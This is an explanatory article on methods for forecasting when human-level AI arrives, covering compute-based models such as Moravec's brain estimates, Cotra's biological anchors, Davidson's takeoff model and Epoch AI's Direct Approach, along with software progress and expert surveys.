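# Forecasting AI from hardware growth, from algorithms and data, and from expert opinion

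## What these forecasts predict and the quantities they use

AI forecasts estimate when computer systems will reach a given level of ability and how quickly they will get there. They focus mostly on human-level AI, a loose term for systems that match people across a wide range of work. Some forecasters extend the growth of computing power, some track improvements in algorithms and training data, and some collect the judgement of experts. Each approach has its own explanation of why AI improves.

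Forecasters who start from hardware hold that AI gets better mainly because computers do. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil all expected breakthroughs once computing power passed certain thresholds, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research institute Epoch AI. The computer scientist Richard Sutton similarly concluded from seventy years of research that general methods that can use more computation work best in the long run. These forecasts need a growth rate for computing power and an estimate of how much a breakthrough would require. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" based its estimate on the human brain, according to the summary in CeSIA's *Forecasting*, part of a textbook on AI safety.

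Others attribute AI progress mainly to software, meaning algorithms and training data. When researchers find a better network design or clean up the text a model learns from, reaching the same ability takes less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of the field's move from LSTMs, an older kind of network for handling text, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If software is the main cause, the pace of AI progress depends heavily on how much research people do and how hard new ideas are to find.

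Forecasts from expert surveys don't rest on a single explanation. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled machine-learning researchers on and off since 2016, and the panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answers new questions every month. Each respondent privately weighs chips, ideas, money and obstacles, and reports only the resulting forecast. The working assumption is that people close to the technology know things that trend lines don't show, such as early signs of diminishing returns.

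### What counts as arrival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so a forecast date for it means little unless the reader knows which definition is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The writer Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

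In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines working without human help could do any task to a higher standard than people and at lower cost. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a juror, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier set a much lower bar for HLMI in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defining it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

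The other target in the AI Impacts surveys is full automation of labour, which AI Impacts defines as the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Cotra's target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is based on AI's effects rather than its skills.

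Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that these terms tend to blur: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society changes as a result. Years can pass between them. Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after that. "AI taking over office work" could therefore refer to either of two dates in his forecast, roughly a decade apart.

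The surveys also put the automation of all occupations decades later than HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports AI Impacts' 2023 round, in which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of all occupations being fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every job, and HLMI should not come first. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, but that explanation does not fit well with the survey questions, in which AI Impacts asked only what machines people could build. The gap narrowed to 56 years in a further round, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. That round gave 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, as Portfolio's *Nem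 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported in Hungary. The survey's researchers do not know why the two dates differ so much, though they think definitions and question wording play a part.

The wording of a question affects the answers even when the event being forecast stays the same. Interviewers can name a probability and ask for the year ("when will the chance reach 50%?") or name a year and ask for the probability. AI Impacts uses both forms, and Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years.

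So dates alone cannot show who is more optimistic. Alexander's 2034 is eight years earlier than the researchers' 2042, but his date is for 90% of knowledge work, while theirs is for every task. That difference could explain the whole gap, or the researchers could even expect the same event sooner than he does. A fair comparison needs the same event, probability and conditions. The HLMI dates, for instance, assume that scientific work continues without major disruption.

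### Training compute and what it costs

Computers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over and over in response to data. The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and training compute (C) is the total number of FLOP that go into a model. A common approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adopt from earlier work, is

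C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Forecasters usually count such figures in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

What that costs depends on hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark. At roughly $30,000 it performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, which comes to some 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for each dollar of purchase price. Training compute then breaks into three factors:

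C = spending on chips × price-performance × length of the training run

Running 480 such chips at full speed for a month would supply the 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model above, and the chips would cost $14.4 million. Real projects cost more because chips rarely run at full speed, thousands of them need cooling, power and fast connections, and very large orders push up prices.

The split is useful because the factors have different causes and limits. CeSIA, using older Epoch AI figures, reports that frontier training compute has grown 4.2x a year since 2010, while hardware performance has grown about 1.35x a year. If price-performance rose at the same rate as hardware performance, the remaining factor of about 3.1x a year must have come from larger budgets and longer runs, so most of what people call hardware growth would be growth in spending.

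### Scaling laws

More compute would be no guide to the future if its effect on models were erratic. Scaling laws are the evidence that it is regular. They are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its compute. A widely used one, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, has the form

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text. L₀ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and the constants a, b, α and β are fitted to measured losses.

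The exponents are well below one, so reducing loss takes large increases in the inputs. With α at 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the middle term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase. This is why forecasters think in orders of magnitude. The formula predicts only loss, so forecasters have to judge separately whether a model with a given loss can run a laboratory or keep a company's books.

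### Software progress and effective compute

Scaling laws of this kind describe one set of methods, and better methods move the whole curve. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It combines algorithmic progress, which comes from better architectures and training methods, with data progress, which comes from selecting, cleaning or generating training data more skilfully. Many papers call both together "algorithmic progress". Software progress can also be defined as the rise over time in the capability that a given amount of training compute produces. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it both ways.

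The size of the shift is the compute efficiency gain. If a new architecture reaches with 10²³ FLOP what used to take 3 × 10²³, the gain is 3. Multiplying together all the gains since some starting year gives the accumulated gain, A, and with it the identity on which much of this field rests:

E = C × A

E is effective compute, the amount of computation that a developer with the starting year's methods would have needed to match today's model.

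If training compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year. In orders of magnitude, the two growth rates add, so 0.60 from compute plus 0.48 from efficiency makes 1.08 a year. Over five years, effective compute grows by a factor of about 250,000, while training compute alone grows by a factor of about 1,000. The 3x is a round figure, close to what Ho and colleagues estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

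They arrived at it by treating better methods as equivalent to extra parameters and extra data. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of data (D), so the growth rates of the two add. For example, using invented numbers, if better methods doubled a model's effective size every 24 months and its effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

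In the identity, doubling A has the same effect as doubling the chip budget. But in practice, Epoch AI points out, a better algorithm improves every chip already installed, whereas better hardware helps only those who buy the new chips.

### Software as a remainder

Nobody observes A directly. An analyst measures a new model's capability, works out how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach it, and divides by the compute that the developer actually used. Whatever compute does not explain goes down as software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, liken this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more labour or more capital and so credit to productivity. (In their notation C stands for capability and T for training compute, and A is C divided by T.)

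*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on how long professional tasks take with the help of language models. It estimates the total effect of newer models over calendar time at 0.083 and the effect of training compute alone at 0.048, and attributes the difference, 0.035, to algorithmic progress. But that difference also includes people getting better at working with the tools, which is not a property of the model.

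The remainder also includes errors. Suppose a model's capability implies a twelvefold rise in effective compute, and the analyst believes that training compute rose fourfold. The analyst then attributes the remaining factor of 3 to software. If the developer had in fact raised training compute sixfold without disclosing it, the true software factor was 2. Outsiders can easily make this mistake because they often do not know how much compute a model took. A developer who tunes a model to do well on particular tests also raises its measured capability, and the analyst may mistake the extra gain for better software.

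Writing E as C times A treats the two as separate, so an innovation yields the same gain in a small model as in a huge one. But some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their efficiency gain grows with training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that measured gains differed greatly with scale. To the extent that this finding is right, part of the remainder attributed to software would not have appeared without the extra compute.

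### Inputs and outputs

The identity contains only inputs to making a model, while AGI and HLMI are defined by what the finished system can do. To forecast either from those inputs, a forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute it requires, which no trend shows. Cotra based this estimate on biology. Epoch AI assumes a relation between effective compute and the share of work tasks that AI can perform, and lets users of its model change the assumption.

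Outputs can also rise without more training compute. Developers can let a finished model compute for longer on each problem, which uses more inference compute. Epoch AI estimates that, within limits, increasing inference compute by one to two orders of magnitude can substitute for increasing training compute by about one. At the less favourable rate, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given a hundred times its usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10³¹. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including the use of more inference compute, although more compute for initial training still helps.

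Two measures of output recur in current forecasts, and Cunningham and colleagues consider both flawed. One is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Their estimate for OpenAI's o3, about 110 minutes, is how long the work takes a person, not how long o3 ran.

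The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, although Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone.

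## Forecasting from hardware growth

One of the oldest ways to predict when human-level AI will arrive is to estimate how much computing a human brain does and project when a machine that powerful will be cheap. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on this calculation from the early 1970s. Later forecasters still compared a computing requirement with a growth curve, but they used the computation needed to train a mind instead of the power needed to run one.

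### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power is equivalent to a given amount of nerve tissue. He chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement, because engineers had already written robot vision programs that do much the same.

The retina processes about ten images a second, each with about a million points, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes

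100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each one. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is a weak test, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible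 too.

The estimate also assumes very efficient software, which someone would still have to write. It allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target. He didn't expect anyone to use them to imitate a person, since machines costing tens of millions of dollars were more useful for other work. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

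He needed a price curve for that. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, some 18 doublings short of the target. Computers would reach the target in 2016 if capacity doubled every 12 months, in 2025 if it doubled every 18 months and in 2034 if it doubled every two years. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s, with enough power in home computers before 2030.

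*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounted how his estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain had changed. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10¹² operations a second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he worked from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10¹³, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. For *Robot*, a decade later, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That gave 10¹⁴, which he expected in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. In 2004 he was still using the figures from *Robot*, and he noted that Virginia Tech had just built a machine capable of over 10¹³ operations a second for about $6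 million.

The second book's target was a hundred times harder than the first's, requiring ten times the computation at a tenth of the price, yet the forecast date hardly changed. Moravec attributed this to newer data showing that prices were falling faster. When growth is quick, even a large error in the estimated requirement has little effect on the forecast. At one doubling a year, a hundredfold error moves the forecast date by less than seven years.

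In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second at every connection. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil still expected computers to reach the brain's level around 2020 because he assumed that capacity would double every year, starting from 2 billion calculations a second for $2,000 in 1997. He argued that each generation of technology helps people build the next one faster, which he called the law of accelerating returns.

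### Why more computation should bring better AI

Hardware is useless without a program to run on it. Moravec's adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec replied that AI improves as fast as its researchers' computers do, and that those computers barely got faster from 1960 to 1990. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful over those decades, but the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell while the number of research groups grew, so the groups used each improvement in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the power available to a program doubled every year. Within the decade, machines were reading text, recognising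 speech and driving across the country.

Much else changed in the 1990s, so the timing alone proves little. Chess is better evidence, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the lean decades for the publicity. Chess programs reached world-champion level while most other AI research was only beginning to recover. But chess has fixed rules and suits brute-force search unusually well, and Moravec himself gave some of the credit to "a handful of good ideas".

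He also noticed that extra computing power changed the kind of program people wrote. On a 1-MIPS machine, code that experts had polished by hand worked best. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh so many possibilities that nobody could set its parameters by hand, and learning from examples worked better. For example, software for reading printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s, but ten years later the best programs learned everything from data.

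Richard Sutton made this into a general rule in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers like to build what they know about a problem into their systems, which is satisfying and helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes theirs. Sutton saw this in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows. He attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation, which gives researchers much bigger computers within a few years than the ones they designed for.

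This is probably the best argument for expecting compute to matter most, but it doesn't give a date. Ideas are still important, because search and learning are algorithms too, and some learning methods use extra computation much better than others.

In 2022, Epoch AI explained why a forecaster might concentrate on compute. It noted that many successful deep-learning methods had existed for decades before researchers had the machines to make them competitive. It also compared the growth in compute, about 10 billion-fold since 2010, with the gain in algorithmic efficiency, 44-fold since 2012. However, much of the growth in compute came from bigger budgets, and the efficiency figure covered only image recognition.

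### Biological Anchors

Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second is the computing speed needed to run a mind. He expected large factory computers to train robots and copy the results into smaller machines, but he didn't estimate how much training a humanlike robot would need. This omission mattered once training became the main expense. At Moravec's rate, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in 32 years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), but it was plainly less capable than an educated adult. Either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought, or machines were learning less efficiently than people do.

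Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* recounts how Ajeya Cotra took up the training question in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She asked when an AI project might be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. Answering this requires estimating how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when anyone could pay for it.

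For the requirement, Cotra treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. It is far from obvious which computation to count, so she built six probability distributions, or anchors. (Accounts differ on the number. Alexander says five, and Epoch AI speaks of four kinds of anchor but lists six, because one kind comes in three versions.)

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
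|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-level processing, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
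| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count computation directly. Cotra raised the lifetime figure because human inventions are rarely as efficient as their natural counterparts. Without an adjustment, the anchor would also have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing *StarCraft II*, had used enough compute for transformative AI. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each did, on average, as much computation as a nematode worm.

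The three horizon anchors take more steps. They start from the computation the brain does in a "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. The next step is to give the model as many parameters as neural networks of that processing power usually have, and to use scaling results to estimate how many data points a network of that size needs. The requirement is then

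training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the computation per subjective second, D is the number of data points and H is the effective horizon length. H is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model that guesses the next word finds out at once. A model learning to run a company might wait years for a single useful signal, and since H multiplies everything else, every data point becomes that much more expensive.

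Nobody knew which horizon was right, and Cotra called this her largest source of uncertainty. The medians for the short-horizon and long-horizon versions differ by five orders of magnitude. The genome anchor also uses a long horizon, but it needs less data because the genome has comparatively few bytes.

The combined distribution runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Starting from the anchor that requires the least compute, the running total of the weights reaches 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so the median is around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP.

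To estimate when training would become affordable, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

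The forecast compares the compute a developer can afford each year with the distribution of compute that transformative AI might require. If a developer can afford the equivalent of 10³³ FLOP at 2020 efficiency in a given year, the chance that transformative AI is affordable by then is the share of the distribution below 10³³. Until the limits on growth take effect, Cotra's three rates together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so a tenfold higher requirement delays the date by roughly two and a half years. The five orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons therefore correspond to about 13 years, but would correspond to five if effective compute grew tenfold a year.

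The result was a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation and other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Cotra released the report as a draft and described her numbers as "very much in flux".

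### Takeoff Speeds and the feedback from automation

In Cotra's calculation, AI systems don't help build their successors. Her colleague Tom Davidson added this effect in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He kept the idea of a training requirement and asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it.

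Davidson first estimated the gap in effective compute between those two levels. Cotra's median requirement was about 11 orders of magnitude above the largest models of the day. Davidson judged those models to be well short of the 20% level, so he subtracted the extra compute needed to reach it, which left an upper limit of about nine orders of magnitude. Differences in brain size between people suggested a gap of less than one order of magnitude, but the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had taken about two and seemed smaller than the step from a fifth of all work to the whole of it. From hints like these, Davidson settled on a range of one to nine orders of magnitude, with values around four most likely.

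How fast the world crosses the gap depends partly on money. As AI becomes more impressive, investors pay for larger training runs. AI also begins to do part of the research on chips and algorithms, which brings better AI sooner.

One of Davidson's examples shows how strong this could be. Suppose that 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software in two years, which is 40,000 years of work, and that by the time of AGI the next doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. Suppose also that developers trained the AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months. If they use a tenth of the same computers to run copies of it, and each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, they can run about 100 million at once. If each copy is as productive as a human researcher, they finish the 4 million years of work in less than a month.

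But that only follows if 100 million researchers can work side by side without waiting for one another, for experiments or for new chips. Davidson dealt with such bottlenecks through a formula that economists use to describe how well machines can replace people. A simple version with two equally weighted inputs is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, K is the work that machines do, L is the work that people do, and ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. Davidson chose −0.5 for ρ, from similar cases in economics. If K and L both start at 1, then Y is 1, and even unlimited machine work can raise it only to 4, since the human part holds up the rest. If automation cuts the human weight from a half to a tenth, the ceiling rises to 100. This is why most of the acceleration in such a model comes late, when few tasks remain that only people can do.

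Davidson ran many simulations with different inputs. In the typical run, AI went from automating 20% of work to automating 100% in about three years, and full automation arrived around 2043, roughly a decade before Cotra's median. The date is sensitive to the assumed training requirement, but the burst of acceleration persists unless bottlenecks are severe or researchers gain very little from working in parallel.

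### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed in 2023, estimates the compute requirement from a scaling law instead of from the brain. The loss above the unavoidable minimum, L − L₀, reflects how far a model's text differs from human text. A perfect judge gains a little evidence from this difference with each token, so when the difference halves, the judge needs about twice as many tokens to tell the model's text from a human's.

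Suppose the difference becomes so small that an expert could read an entire scientific paper by the model without being able to tell it from a real one. Cheap automated science of this kind would probably be transformative. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens, but the task might involve more or less text, so Epoch AI used a range of 2,000 to 222,000. Epoch AI also guessed that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as perfect judges to tell the difference.

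The remaining step is to find how much compute brings the difference down far enough. If developers balance model size and data in the best way, the scaling law implies

L − L₀ ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Epoch AI's central values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the exponent is about −0.15. Halving the difference then takes about 90 times as much compute, and so does doubling the length of text that has to pass. Epoch AI's range for the length of text alone therefore makes the compute requirement vary by about 13 orders of magnitude, the distance between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Epoch AI got that range by polling its own staff. Forecasters can use fitted data to estimate how loss falls, but they still have to judge what counts as good enough.

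Epoch AI reduced the probability of low compute requirements, since training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It also treated the result as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate good reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text to near perfection. It therefore shifted the whole distribution down, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP, for example, became 10³⁰.

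The model projects how much effective compute developers can afford much as Cotra's does, from spending, hardware and algorithms. Each simulation draws values for these and for the compute that transformative AI requires, and transformative AI arrives when effective compute passes that requirement. The model gave a 57% chance of this by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI presented the result as an illustration of where current trends lead and said it was not the organization's overall view.

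This median and Cotra's are 23 years apart, although both forecasts assume that compute drives AI. Part of the difference comes from their assumed rates of software progress, which can strongly affect even a forecast based on compute. Cotra's halving times are equivalent to 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, while Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for image recognition and adjusted it for other kinds of model.

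### How well anyone can know the requirement

Cotra's anchors contradict one another. If a lifetime's worth of computation is enough, repeating evolution isn't necessary, so an average of the two reflects a forecaster's uncertainty rather than describing a mechanism. Alexander thinks this does little harm. He argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. That makes the forecast less sensitive to its oddest anchors, but it doesn't show that the middle ones are accurate.

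Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended a more modest use of the report. He accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method valuable, because a forecaster can learn from its bounds without trusting its median. If even the most demanding anchors become affordable this century, it is hard to argue that a lack of computing power must keep AI many centuries away.

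However, the evolution anchor is an unreliable upper limit because it includes only the computation done by nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating enough of the animals' environment for intelligence to be useful, and this could take far more computation than simulating the brains.

All three models also assume that ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape and computing power as a slow flood. The water had covered arithmetic and reached chess and theorem proving, and it would reach social skills and hand-eye coordination last. In this picture, ability doesn't jump suddenly at any particular level of computing power.

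Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, expect more abrupt progress. They point to human evolution, where a modest change from other apes led to science and spaceflight, and they think a new kind of AI could make calculations about deep learning irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, rejected Cotra's method partly for this reason.

Scaling laws support the smooth view, since loss has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute. But some ability could improve suddenly even while loss declines smoothly, and Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude between partial and full automation would then be of little use.

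### Whether the forecasts restate Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's long report rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. (Moore's law is strictly about the number of transistors on a chip, but in this debate it stands for the steady fall in the price of computation.) If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people will eventually be able to afford any amount, even enough to rerun evolution. The anchors would then add detail but have little effect on the conclusion.

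Her own figures give the objection some support. Removing about four orders of magnitude of compute from the forecast lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 78% to 52%, and removing about three more lowers it to 34%. Defenders answered that such drops are expected when a forecaster spreads the estimate of required compute over some twenty orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude changes the probability by about six percentage points, whether it comes from cheaper chips, bigger budgets or better algorithms.

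Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions. Cotra's also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth, he said, and it is still useful for calculating a date given its assumptions. That is true, but the comparison with a meteor is too generous, because meteor strikes are very rare, whereas the price trend had already slowed before Cotra wrote.

Cotra's forecast also depends more on Moore's law for later dates than for earlier ones. Between 2025 and 2050, her assumptions make computation about 1,000 times cheaper. Better algorithms contribute roughly another factor of 1,000, and higher spending could contribute a factor of up to 6,000 if it stayed below its limit of 1% of GDP. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for about a third of the total increase, measured in orders of magnitude. Once spending reaches the limit, it can grow only as fast as the economy, so the forecast for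 the rest of the century depends more on hardware prices. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore much stronger against the 78% probability for 2100 than against the median.

Matthew Barnett questioned the price trend in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Over the previous ten years, the price had halved only about every 3.5 years. Cotra knew this but assumed a halving time of 2.5 years, because the price had fallen faster over a much longer period that included several changes of hardware, and because a new Nvidia chip looked like a large improvement on the last one. Barnett found neither reason convincing and thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

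Over fifty years, computation becomes a million times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years, but only about 20,000 times cheaper if it halves every 3.5 years. The difference is 1.7 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to roughly ten percentage points at the rate above. The slower decline also weakens Karnofsky's argument from limits. Barnett pointed out that under Cotra's conservative assumptions, developers would not come close to affording the computation the evolution anchor calls for by 2100.

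Barnett's main complaint was that the forecast was overconfident. Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used single numbers for prices, spending and algorithms, so the final forecast left out her uncertainty about those three. Barnett thought that proper ranges would make the result wider and later, and that it would then hardly narrow his earlier view that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away. The Direct Approach later used ranges for all of these inputs.

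Some readers disagreed about "later". One replied that extra uncertainty thickens both tails of a distribution, so it should also raise the probability of transformative AI before 2030. The same reader suggested that Barnett was looking at the wrong price. Training runs use chips designed for AI, better networking and less precise arithmetic, which could make the price of AI computation fall faster than the price of computation in general for at least a few years, and perhaps for ten. Epoch AI built such gains into the Direct Approach but capped them at a factor of 250, because designers can specialise a chip only so far. Another commenter doubted that the price trend could last, because the cost of a new chip factory was doubling about every four years.

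Forecasters can extend the growth of training compute directly, without forecasting the price of computation. Epoch AI did this in a separate projection, starting from a doubling time of six months. Growth that fast comes more from rising budgets than from cheaper chips, so over a few years slower growth in spending would matter more than a slower fall in prices. Epoch AI did not expect the projection to be especially accurate in the longer run, largely because it thought Moore's law might break down within the next few decades.

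## Forecasting from algorithms and data

Every hardware forecast depends on an estimate of how much computation human-level AI requires. People who put software first reply that this amount depends on what researchers know, and might range from what a 1990s home computer could provide, with good enough methods, to more than any computer could provide, with bad enough ones. They disagree about what is still missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky points to undiscovered methods, while others think breakthroughs depend on getting the right training data. Economic models of AI research treat software as the product of research effort, which AI systems may one day provide.

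### Undiscovered methods

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a long attack on Cotra's report, written as a dialogue between himself and imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. It prompted several more essays, including Alexander's *Biological Anchors*.

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the growth of hardware, but they have no such graph for knowledge and don't know how steeply the hardware requirement falls as knowledge grows. Since AGI arrives when the available hardware meets that requirement, they can't predict its date from hardware growth alone.

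Moravec and Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need. Yudkowsky objected that the brain shows only how much computation evolution's design uses, and that engineers will use other designs. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

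When Moravec wrote *Mind Children* in 1988, he could not have known that developers would later spend far more computation on training a system than on running it. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 separate models. Its makers would have gained little by putting the same computation into one big network, since nobody yet knew how to train networks with many layers well. A forecaster in 2007 who knew future chip prices exactly still could not have worked out from them what the computation could achieve.

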